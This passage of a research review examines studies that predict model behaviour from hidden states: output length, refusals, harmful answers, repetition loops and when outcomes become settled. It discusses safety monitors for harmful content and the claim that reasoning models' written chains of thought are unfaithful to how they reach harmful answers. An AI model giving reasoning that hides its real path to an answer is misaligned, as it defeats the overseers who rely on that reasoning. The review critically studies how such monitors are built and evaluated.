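Even the ordinary probe had much lower error than both text models, so hidden states did better against text models here than against the strongest text baselines for correctness. The lead was smaller for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the probe's error on Alpaca was 189 tokens and the BERT-type model's was 200. The comparison with the model's own estimates is less fair because the model was asked for the number of words, while the errors are in tokens, and the paper mentions no conversion.

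Wen and colleagues attribute the success of OUTLETS to the draft network's training, which teaches it to look several tokens ahead. But when they trained the same network only to predict length, it did about as well at the prompt and slightly better during the output. Using a larger trained network therefore seems to matter more than training it to draft.

They also report that OUTLETS's error on ShareGPT fell from 80.6 tokens at the prompt to 67.6 during the output, which they take as a sign that the forecast improves as the text develops. Counting down from the first forecast never gives a larger error than that forecast and often gives a smaller one, so part of the fall could have happened without any new information. The ordinary probe's error on ShareGPT rose from 84.9 to 90.4 tokens, so counting down from its first forecast would have been more accurate than making a new forecast from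 the hidden state at every token.

### How accurate a scheduler's forecasts need to be

Wen and colleagues used their static forecasts to schedule 1,914 ShareGPT requests on a heavily loaded system running three copies of the model. The usual policy assigned requests to the copies in rotation and ran them in order of arrival. The new policy sent each request to the copy with the least predicted work and ran the shortest requests first. Among requests with outputs under 800 tokens, 99% finished within 39.0 seconds, down from 59.8 seconds under the usual policy. Total output per second rose by 3.3%, and long requests did not get slower.

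In a second experiment, they kept the shortest-first rule and changed only the predictor. They used a slower setting that makes outputs reproducible, so the times are not comparable with those from the first experiment. The last three columns give the time in seconds within which 99% of requests finished.

| Predictor | Error (tokens) | Short outputs | Medium outputs | Long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
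| None | n/a | 91.7 | 119.8 | 166.5 |
| Own estimate | 1,012 | 87.7 | 120.5 | 165.8 |
| BERT-type model | 308 | 46.3 | 115.2 | 159.1 |
| Probe | 265 | 46.3 | 110.9 | 160.4 |
| OUTLETS | 220 | 46.1 | 105.9 | 156.9 |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 46.1 | 95.7 | 153.7 |

For short requests, a text model with an error of 308 tokens worked as well as a perfect forecast. The scheduler only needs to put requests in roughly the right order, and any decent predictor can separate short answers from very long ones. Better forecasts helped mainly with medium-length outputs. The computation added by the predictor also matters. OUTLETS adds very little if the server already uses speculative decoding, but Wen and colleagues had turned that off for these tests.

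### When the model writes "Wait"

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the length forecast responds to events in the text by using the word "Wait", which often marks a new attempt at a problem. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote the word in its GSM8K test responses, so they switched to Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of 1,287 responses.

When "Wait" appeared, the forecast of the remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable positions in other responses it fell by 0.7. The forecast rose at 95% of the occurrences of "Wait" and at 48% of the comparison positions. None of the 7,938 different tokens produced a larger average rise.

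The forecast can rise like this even if the earlier one was as good as possible, because the length can depend on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet. Suppose that at some point in a solution there is a 10% chance that the model writes "Wait" and tries again, which would leave 340 tokens to go. Otherwise, 40 tokens remain. The best forecast is the average, 0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 40 = 70 tokens. If the model then samples "Wait", the best forecast becomes 340.

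The experiment is weaker evidence that the model itself keeps an estimate of how much it has left to write. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects the word. The length value model, whose only input is the text, also raises its forecast at words such as "wait", "think" and "try", and lowers it at words such as "therefore" and "clearly". A better test would check whether the forecast rises more when "Wait" precedes a long continuation than when it precedes a short one.

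The size of the rise is not reliable either. In one example, the forecast rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. All 55 occurrences were in responses where the probe's errors were larger than usual.

### Making outputs longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues also used the probe's weights to steer the model. While Llama-3.1-8B solved GSM8K problems, they added the probe's weight vector for layer 24, at different strengths, to that layer's hidden state at every position. Solutions averaged 227 tokens without steering. The average was 155 tokens at a strength of −8 and 283 at +8, rising steadily between those strengths.

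This range and layer were the best of those Merzouk and colleagues tried. At layer 16, even the weakest push towards longer outputs sent 67% of them to the 1,024-token limit, and at layer 8 the same push made outputs shorter. They did not steer with random vectors, so they can't rule out that other vectors would have a similar effect, although it would be surprising if an arbitrary vector lengthened outputs in one direction and shortened them in the other. They also did not check whether the shorter solutions were correct.

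In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict how many tokens the model had already written in a one-sentence summary. The count was easy to predict from the attention output of the second layer, probably because transformers receive information about each token's position. They then multiplied the few numbers in that output that best tracked the count by a positive or negative factor. When the prompt stated the desired length in detail, positive factors made the summaries shorter and negative ones made them longer. With less specific prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Changing the numbers least related to the count had little effect, a kind of comparison that Merzouk and colleagues' experiment lacks.

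Zhang and colleagues controlled length without changing any hidden states. They used the length value model to predict how much text would follow each of the most likely next tokens, then made the tokens leading to shorter outputs more probable. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, this gave 86.3% accuracy at an average of 192 tokens, compared with 81.0% at 198 tokens when they told the model to stay within a token budget. Using the length value model nearly doubled generation time, even though the system skipped it at about four-fifths of the steps.

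## Predicting refusals and harmful content

A probe can predict most refusals just by detecting that a request looks harmful, and Ashok and May's probe may have done this. Harmfulness and refusal differ only when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as "how to kill the lights in my room".

An answer can start out harmless and turn harmful partway through. A monitor that raises an alarm after that point has detected the harm rather than predicted it.

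### Recognising harm and refusing

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B 20 unsafe medical requests, such as requests to fabricate trial data, and 20 benign clinical questions. A second model, called a verbalizer, turned Gemma's hidden state at each token into a short description in plain English. A judge model without access to the original request then labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

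Gemma refused 14 of the 20 unsafe requests and answered the other 6. While it processed the requests, a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 it later refused and for none of the benign questions. The concern also appeared for the 6 unsafe requests that Gemma answered, so it indicated that a request looked harmful rather than that Gemma would refuse it. Explicit refusal appeared for only 5 of the 14 while Gemma processed the requests. During the output, it appeared for all 14, mostly at the very start, and for none of the 6 it answered.

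Hauke and colleagues suggest that the model commits to refusing only once it starts generating, but the evidence for this timing is weak. Signs of refusal appeared before the output began for 5 of the 14 requests that Gemma went on to refuse, and never appeared for the 6 it answered. That difference is not statistically significant, but the groups are too small for a difference of this size to be significant. The verbalizer also describes only one layer and was not trained specifically on refusals, so a trained probe might find the signal earlier. The verbalizer can also add information that was never in the hidden state. And because Gemma used greedy decoding, the prompt already determined whether it would refuse.

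The absence of false alarms on 20 benign questions is also less reassuring than it looks, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 16% and the unsafe requests were blatant.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a more specific place where the refusal signal appears. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the state at the last token of the template, which is the pre-generation state. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused (μ_refused) and for harmless requests that it answered (μ_answered). They then gave every other state h a score:

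s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused) − cos(h, μ_answered)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means h is more similar to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered scored, on average, like harmful requests that it refused, and harmless requests that it refused scored like other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the scores instead tracked whether the model refused. This held in all three models, though in Llama-2 only in the later layers. Leaving out the template's closing tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% for Llama-2, 96% to 59% for Llama-3 and 98% to 81% for Qwen2. These tokens therefore seem to contribute to refusals, although removing them also gives the model a format that was rare in its training data.

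The averages don't show how much the scores overlap. Zhao and colleagues used the score at the end of the request to classify individual requests. Among the harmful requests that each model had answered, this method classified 94% as harmful for Llama-2, but only 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. Those last two models may have answered many harmful requests because their hidden states contained little sign of harm.

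A refusal signal in the pre-generation state may also predict only the first token, because these models usually refuse with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Dong and colleagues blocked this shortcut by asking for an explanation first. The problem doesn't arise in reasoning models, because the refusal comes after the chain of thought.

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to study refusals that have nothing to do with harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has two prompts that the model refuses and two close variants that it answers. In one set, for example, a model might refuse to give a fictional person's phone number because it has no such information, and a real person's number for privacy reasons.

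A linear probe on the pre-generation state distinguished the safety refusals from their matched variants with 82% to 86% accuracy, depending on the model. The same probe distinguished the knowledge refusals from their variants with 80% to 86% accuracy, without training on them. A probe that detected only harm couldn't have done this, so the state probably contains something common to both kinds of refusal. However, the answered variants all replace a problematic name or target with an ordinary one, and the probe might partly detect that substitution. A probe trained on the knowledge refusals did much worse on the safety refusals, with 58% to 63% accuracy, perhaps because it learned cues about unfamiliar names that don't help with harmful requests.

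Son and colleagues kept only sets where all six models refused and answered as intended, so their accuracy figures apply to clear cases and not to requests where a model's behaviour is in doubt.

### The model's own forecast

Models are poor at estimating the length of their answers but much better at predicting their refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Each of the 300 requests had three wordings, and the set covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

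| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Accuracy on requests with 20–40% refusals | Accuracy on requests with 60–80% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

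H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If H is 95% and F is 5%, d′ is 3.29. d′ measures how well the model distinguishes requests it will refuse from requests it will answer, separately from any general tendency to predict one or the other. Llama had a high d′ but low accuracy because it predicted refusal too often, including for 31% of the prompts from requests that it almost always answered.

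These forecasts could still come mostly from recognising harm. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for the middle level of harm and 57% for the level above it. If a model always answered requests at the two safest levels and always refused those at the most harmful one, predicting refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Claude Sonnet 4's own predictions. Sonnet 4's errors fit this explanation, because in 60 of its 63 mistakes it predicted a refusal but did not refuse.

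The lower accuracy on requests with mixed behaviour is partly a result of the design. If a model refuses one of three wordings, the same forecast for all three can be right at most two times out of three. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, so they must have picked up some of the differences between wordings. With three wordings, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the fact that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% does little to support Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and answering.

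### Forecasting an unsafe answer from partial reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used only harmful prompts, so detecting that a request was harmful was not enough to predict the outcome. They tested open reasoning models whose fine-tuning on maths and science problems had made them more likely to give harmful answers.

They let a model complete its chain of thought, then cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from there. An automated evaluator labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The safe answers were mostly refusals. For each cut, they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the last remaining sentence. They compressed this state to 50 numbers, trained a logistic regression to predict the label from them, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

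Only about a quarter to a third of the answers were safe, so a predictor that always said "unsafe" would have had fairly high accuracy. Chan and colleagues therefore mainly report F1 for the safe answers:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of "safe" forecasts that were right, and R is the share of safe answers that the predictor identified. F1 is high only if both are high. The table gives each predictor's F1, as a percentage, for s1.1-7B when the predictor received the complete reasoning.

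| Source of prompts | Probe | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | GPT-4.1-nano | Harmfulness classifier | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 43.6 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 31.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 33.1 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

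Chan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reaches its answer. In one of their examples, the reasoning describes the request as illegal and the model then complies. But weak text monitors could also explain the gap. The harmfulness classifiers check the reasoning for harmful material, which a model may well discuss before it refuses. ModernBERT was trained on the actual task, but text models can perform very differently even with the same input, as Kirin's two text baselines did.

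The probe's lead also depends on the model and the metric. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had a higher F1 than the best harmfulness classifier (58.0 against 52.4) but a lower area under the precision-recall curve (54.2 against 61.1). The area takes all thresholds into account, so the probe's F1 may have been higher mainly because its threshold suited the data.

To test early forecasts, Chan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of the number of sentences the model had already written and the number still to come. They used s1.1-7B with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens. Forecasts were more accurate when the model had written more, and less accurate when they were made further ahead. After 30 to 40 sentences, F1 was about 50 to 60 even with another 50 sentences to go. After at most five sentences, it was 35 to 40 for the most distant forecasts.

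Surprisingly, probes trained only on complete reasoning made these early forecasts better than probes trained for the exact distances. Their F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning often elaborates on a stance the model has already taken. A probe trained on complete reasoning learns to predict the answer the model would give immediately. That prediction also holds for the final answer if further reasoning rarely changes it, as with forced answers on easy exam questions.

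The advantage over the specially trained probes needs another explanation. With enough data, a probe trained for the exact task should do at least as well as one trained for a different task. The specially trained probes probably had fewer useful examples, because not every chain of thought is long enough for each combination, and later sentences can change the outcome, which makes the labels noisier. Topic could also help with transfer. The prompt is the same throughout the reasoning, so a probe that had learned which kinds of harmful request the model tends to refuse would work at any point. An F1 of 50 before the reasoning starts, compared with 27 for random guessing in the version with a 500-token budget, suggests that topic accounts for a good part of the forecast. Testing whether the outcome was already largely determined by then would require rerunning the model from the same prefix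 to estimate the distribution of outcomes.

### When an alarm counts as a forecast

A monitor that runs during generation can raise an alarm at any token. Many evaluations score each response by the monitor's highest score at any token, so a monitor that raises an alarm only after the failure has started can have the same AUROC as one that raises it beforehand.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it runs out of tokens. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. A judge model marked the first token of each loop, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data.

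Their evaluation first fixes a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy responses that may trigger an alarm. With a budget of 5%, they set the threshold to the lowest value that triggers alarms on at most 5% of the healthy validation responses. They then apply that threshold to new responses and compare the first alarm in each response with the start of the loop. The early-warning rate is

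early-warning rate = failures with a first alarm before the start ÷ failures with any alarm

The early-warning rate excludes missed failures, so it is meaningful only alongside the detection rate, the share of failures that trigger any alarm. A monitor that caught 10 of 100 failures, nine of them in advance, would have an early-warning rate of 90% while missing most failures.

The table shows the results for linear probes on the models' own hidden states. The random alarms flag tokens by chance within the same budget, so their early-warning rate reflects only how late in a response the loops tend to start.

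| Model | Loops | AUROC | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Random alarms' early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before the loop |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after the loop began |

The Mistral probe detected nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the token limit is a more extreme case. Its AUROC was at least 0.998 on all three models, because every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do. But its early-warning rate was zero.

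De Negri and colleagues also trained small adapters in the layers below the probe to make the signal easier to detect. With each adapted probe at its best layer, the early-warning rate was 72% for Apertus, 58% for Llama and 39% for Mistral. Adapted probes need a second forward pass through those layers because the adapters must not change the model's output.

The probes could get some of their early warnings on Apertus and Llama just by detecting that a response is long, because loops in these models usually start after a healthy response would have ended. On prompts from two sources that were not in the probes' training data, the early-warning rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although the probes still caught almost every loop. Simple rules that measured repetition or the model's confidence gave only a few more early warnings than random alarms did, but these rules were not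 trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trained text classifier could match the probes.

Because loops are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct early warnings. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses ended in a loop, and the false-alarm rate was 5.6%, slightly above the 5% budget. In 1,000 responses, the probe would warn of about 21 of 32 loops before they began and raise about 54 false alarms. If the system stopped a response at every early alarm, it would stop more than twice as many healthy responses as looping ones.

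Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on how researchers define the start of the failure. De Negri and colleagues use the first token of the first loop, although a reader cannot recognise a loop until the pattern begins to repeat. Their evaluation therefore counts an alarm during the first pass through the pattern as late, even though it comes before a reader could notice the loop. With a harmful answer, by contrast, a reader may infer from an opening such as "Sure, here is how" that the model will comply, so an alarm could come before any harmful content but after the point where a reader would say the failure began.

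### Harmful turns partway through an answer

Few studies of harmful content measure alarms this way. In a review of earlier work, De Negri and colleagues found no evaluation that both fixed the false-alarm rate and credited alarms raised before the labeled start of the failure.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, report that their monitor reached an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, after an average of 18% of a response's tokens. This may not be a forecast, because the harm may start in the first sentence. In that case, the monitor has already let harmful text through by the time it stops the response.

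Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a text model called StreamGuard explicitly to forecast harm. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, they generated M continuations and had a safety classifier give each completed response a harm score O_m between 0 and 1. The training target was the average:

v(x, t) = (1/M) Σ_m O_m

With this target, "To build a bomb, first you must" can get a high score before any instructions appear, while a neutral opening like "The" gets a low score even if that response later turns harmful. The continuations came from a fixed set of four Llama and Qwen models, so the target reflects the risk that a typical model's continuation would be harmful. A model that nearly always refuses at that point could get the same score as one that complies.

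StreamGuard raised an alarm on time for 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. An alarm was on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so one raised halfway through the harmful instructions counted the same as one raised before them. In 91% of the examples, the first sentence of the response was already unsafe, which left little text to forecast from. Although StreamGuard's target is a forecast, this test can't show whether its alarms predicted harmful content or detected it after it had begun.

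A monitor called ToRA detects harmful content quickly but gives almost no advance warning. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested it on 813 unsafe responses from the same collection. With false alarms limited to 5%, ToRA caught 83.6% of the unsafe responses, and its median alarm came 5 tokens after the harm began. Its median peak score was 0.002 before the unsafe passage and 0.984 afterwards.

A probe that warns of harm earlier can score worse, depending on how researchers label the data. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a hidden-state probe whose evaluation labels every token before the unsafe passage as safe. High scores on those tokens lower the probe's token-level AUROC, even if they correctly anticipate the harm. SingProbe's best token-level AUROC of 0.948 therefore measures how well it locates the harmful passage.

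PreAct-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, comes closer to testing forecasts. According to De Negri and colleagues, it cuts off an agent's record before the first openly unethical step and tests whether language models, safety classifiers and a linear probe can predict that such a step will follow. Half the runs in its test set go on to include such a step, and the benchmark sets no limit on false alarms. A monitor's score may therefore be a poor guide to how many harmless runs it would interrupt in ordinary use, where unethical steps should be much rarer.

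## Measuring when the outcome is settled

The text of a run doesn't show when its outcome became settled, because that depends on how other runs from the same prefix would have ended. A repetition loop is easier to time because it has a first token, so researchers can check whether an alarm came before it. To find when an outcome is settled, researchers have rerun the model from each prefix, compared the probabilities of the possible answers at each token, or cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. These methods can give very different times for the same run.

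### How sampling settles an outcome

Let p be the probability that a run from the current prefix ends in answer A. When the model samples another token, p moves to a new value that depends on the token. If we weight the possible new values by the probabilities of their tokens, their average is exactly the old value:

p_t = Σ_w P(w) · p_{t+1}(w)

Here P(w) is the probability that the next token is w, and p_{t+1}(w) is the probability of A once w is in the text. Suppose p is 0.7 and the next token determines which of two methods the model uses to solve a problem. One token has a probability of 0.68 and raises p to 0.98. The other has a probability of 0.32 and lowers p to 0.10. The average is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.70.

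The expected later value of p is therefore its current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, where a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

This property limits how much p can move. By the end of a run, p is either 1 or 0. If it starts at p_0, the total change is 1 − p_0 with probability p_0, and −p_0 with probability 1 − p_0. The average of its square is

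p_0(1 − p_0)² + (1 − p_0)p_0² = p_0(1 − p_0)

The total change is also the sum of the changes at each token. Squaring that sum gives the square of every change, plus products of pairs of changes. The products average out to zero, because the later change in each pair is zero on average whatever the earlier one was. This leaves

average of Σ_t (p_{t+1} − p_t)² = p_0(1 − p_0)

A run that starts at 0.7 therefore has 0.21 of uncertainty to resolve. In the example, a single token changes p by +0.28 or −0.60, and the average squared change is about 0.168. That token resolves 80% of the uncertainty, and the rest of the output resolves the remaining 20%.

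Large jumps must therefore be rare. A jump of at least 0.3 adds at least 0.09 to the sum of squared jumps, so runs that start at 0.7 can average at most 2.3 of them. A token that the model was almost certain to write also can't cause a large jump. If a token had a 95% chance, the value of p after that token already had 95% of the weight in the average, so sampling it can move p by at most 0.05.

Once p is close to 1, it seldom falls far. Suppose p has reached 0.95, so 5% of runs from that point will end in another answer. About half of the runs in which p later falls to 0.5 will end in another answer. Because that half must be part of the 5%, p can fall that far in at most 10% of runs.

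These results describe averages over randomly sampled runs. Among runs that ended in A, p must rise on average, so a plot of only those runs will seem to show growing commitment even if they differ from the other runs only by chance. Under greedy decoding, p is 0 or 1 from the start, so there is no settling time to measure.

### Rerunning the model from every token

The most direct way to estimate p is to run the model many times from each prefix and count the answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* did this for GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model first wrote one answer, called the base path, by greedy decoding. At every token of the base path, the researchers considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations from each, and a second model extracted the final answers. Each question took about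 a million tokens and cost about $2.

A token is a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative would greatly change the distribution of outcomes. In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. At the first token, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome but had only about 40% of the probability. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia Sara" instead, and almost all the probability moved to her. The next reasoning step contained another false statement about Mia Sara, but the outcome was already settled.

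Some forks came at less obvious places. In a maths problem whose answer was 21, the model's most likely final answer was $3,528 if it opened a bracket at one point and $504 if it wrote "by" there instead.

To find such points automatically, the researchers measured how far the outcome distribution had moved from its starting point and tested for sudden breaks in that curve. The share of questions with at least one break varied widely between tasks:

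| Task | Questions with a break |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| AQuA algebra | 30% |
| GSM8K school maths | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin as people flip it | 0% |

With 30 questions per task, the differences between the middle rows could easily be due to chance. The top and bottom rows are more informative. On the letter task, the outcome often stayed unsettled until the model wrote the answer itself, while on the coin task it was usually settled before the first token.

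Some of the breaks are probably not real forks. The study found that breaks were slightly more common at tokens the model was likely to write, and that many of the clearest breaks came at such tokens. As shown above, a token with a 95% chance can move an outcome's probability by at most 5 percentage points. A large break at such a token must be either sampling noise or a real fork that the method slightly misplaced.

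The study also estimated the chance of getting through a whole answer without sampling a token that leads to a very different distribution. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, but these low figures don't show that text generation is extremely unstable. The figure for the coin task was 20%, which can't mean that four in five real runs sample such a token, because the outcome hardly ever changed. If an outcome has a probability of 99% at the start, a shift as large as the study's threshold can occur in at most about 6% of runs.

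### Separating forks from noise

Two estimates based on 30 samples each can differ a lot by chance. If the true probability is 0.5 at two neighbouring tokens, the estimates will typically differ by about 0.13. With 200 samples at each token, they will typically differ by about 0.05. Thirty samples are also too few to show that an outcome is settled. Even if all 30 runs end the same way, the true chance of a different ending could be almost 10%. It takes 59 identical results to bring that upper limit below 5%.

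Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the movement in these curves is noise. They used 100 MMLU questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 200 samples for each likely alternative at every token for the first model and at every sentence for the second, or 1.77 billion tokens in total. (An AI agent called Silico produced the research and the first draft of the paper under human direction.)

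The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples. We would expect this if the differences came only from sampling. With 1,000 samples, the curves for individual questions were smooth except at a few sharp forks. Most of the jitter in the earlier curves therefore probably came from using too few samples, and most tokens have little effect on the outcome.

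Bigelow and colleagues also give a more exact definition of a fork. They measure the distance between the outcome distributions p and q at two neighbouring positions by

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

where k runs over the possible answers. With only two answers, this is just the change in the probability of either one. They call a position a fork if the distance exceeds a threshold of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. Their tests at the two higher thresholds used only 35 and 21 questions, which suggests that most of the 100 questions had no fork that large.

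Because the curves are smooth between forks, the estimate at each position can also use samples from neighbouring positions. Bigelow and colleagues first split each curve at its apparent forks, then averaged the answer counts of nearby positions within each segment. When they sampled at every fourth token, this made 5 samples as informative as 25 and 30 as informative as about 100. It gave no gain with 100 samples.

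The method is least accurate near forks, where accuracy matters most. At forks of 0.20 or more, the smoothed curves were slightly less accurate than the raw ones. Sampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks, so sparse sampling can miss a fork altogether. Some forks may also reflect the length of the output more than a choice between answers. In one example, the fork came where the reasoning model's continuations stopped reaching any answer, and the researchers had limited each continuation to 1,536 tokens.

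### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues showed with their probe that a hidden state can replace some of this sampling. They also tested whether steering works better while the outcome is not yet settled. Their main example was the book-price problem, where the word "loss" at the 114th token shifts the outcome from a 3% profit to a 3% loss.

To build a steering vector, they sampled 500 runs that ended in "3% profit" and 500 that ended in another answer, then took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They added the vector at one token of the original answer and at every later token, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the model answered "3% profit" than without steering.

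Steering worked fairly well up to the 114th token but almost never worked afterwards. The drop isn't just a ceiling effect, because "3% profit" had become unlikely after the fork, which left more room for improvement. Across token positions, the success of steering correlated with the original probability of "3% profit" at 0.57, both on a log scale. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64.

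The pattern supports the idea that a model is easier to steer before an outcome is settled, but the evidence is limited. Zur and colleagues chose the four questions because the model's most common answer appeared in only 40% to 60% of runs. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their preceding text, so the hundred or more positions in each answer are far from independent tests. Position could also explain part of the correlation, since an early intervention has more text left to change. It would be better to compare steering at equally late tokens in two answers, one whose outcome is still open and one whose outcome is settled.

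Zur and colleagues took the vector from the position where hidden states best separated the two groups. This was around the 200th token, when the answer was probably already in the text, so the vector may represent an answer that the model has already written. The vector also worked earlier in the text, but this does not show that the model normally uses the same direction to reach its answer.

### Scoring both answers at every token

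If a question has only two possible answers, a researcher can compare their probabilities at each token without sampling any continuations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tried this with Qwen3-4B. The model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, using a five-line template. The first three lines were two partial sums and the total, the fourth was "even" or "odd", and the last was the verdict, "yes" or "no".

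At each token before the verdict, they calculated the probability that the model would continue with a complete "yes" verdict, and did the same for "no". The log-probability of a continuation y_1 … y_n after a prefix x is

S(y | x) = Σ_i log P(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of "yes" against "no":

δ = S(yes | x) − S(no | x)

If these were the only two possible continuations, the logistic formula used for probes would convert δ to the probability of "yes", so a δ of 2 would give 88%.

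The commitment time is the first token at which δ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ does not change sign before the verdict. Suppose the model eventually answers "yes" and δ is 2.5, −1, 0.5, 2.4, 1.8 and 6 at the last six tokens before the verdict. The commitment time is the fourth of these tokens. δ is also above 2 at the first token, but it changes sign at the second. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict, which is 3 here.

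Zhang and colleagues ran the test on three versions of the parity task and one task in which the model compared two sums. They also tried a simple rule that could run live. The rule stopped as soon as the absolute value of δ was at least 2 and the last three available values of δ had the same sign.

| Task | Mean lead (tokens) | Median lead | Mean lead in a stricter repeat | Live rule matched the final answer |
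|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Comparing two sums | 31.1 | 36 | 13.7 | 95% |

(The median for the comparison task covers only the 54 runs with a correct answer.)

The mean leads ranged from 17 to 31 tokens, in responses whose verdict came after 37 to 54 tokens. On the parity tasks, the mean overstates the typical lead, because a few long leads pull it up and half the runs had a lead of about 10 tokens or less. Repeating the experiment with tighter control of the output format shortened the leads on every task.

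A reader could also have predicted these verdicts before the last line. The fourth line states whether the total is even, and the third line gives the total, which is enough to work it out. By the definition of onset used here, the outcome becomes visible at that total. Zhang and colleagues count only the explicit verdict, so much of a 10-token lead on parity probably covers text in which the answer is already plain.

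Every mean lead is positive, which is also unsurprising. Just before the model writes "yes", δ will almost always favour "yes", so the lead will nearly always be at least one token, and the useful information is in how long it is.

The live rule stopped almost at once on both tasks. On parity, its forecasts were close to guessing, even though the model's final verdict was always right, so a strong early preference was a poor predictor of the verdict. On the comparison task, the rule was right 95% of the time. The sizes of the numbers in the prompt often make it obvious which sum is larger, whereas the parity of a sum depends on every number in it.

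Zhang and colleagues also trained better live rules, which matched the final answer in 90% to 100% of held-out runs. But these rules did not trigger until the model was at least 65% of the way through its parity response, so they relied on the response following a template of predictable length.

The log-odds depend only on the ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities, so they can be large even when both verdicts are very unlikely. Halfway through a sum, the model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing "yes" next and a one-in-ten-billion chance of writing "no". That gives a δ of 2.3, enough to count as commitment if it lasts, even though the model was about to do more arithmetic. The result also depends on how the verdict is worded. Scoring the bare words "yes" and "no" instead of a full verdict line changed the favoured answer in up to 11% of cases, depending on the task.

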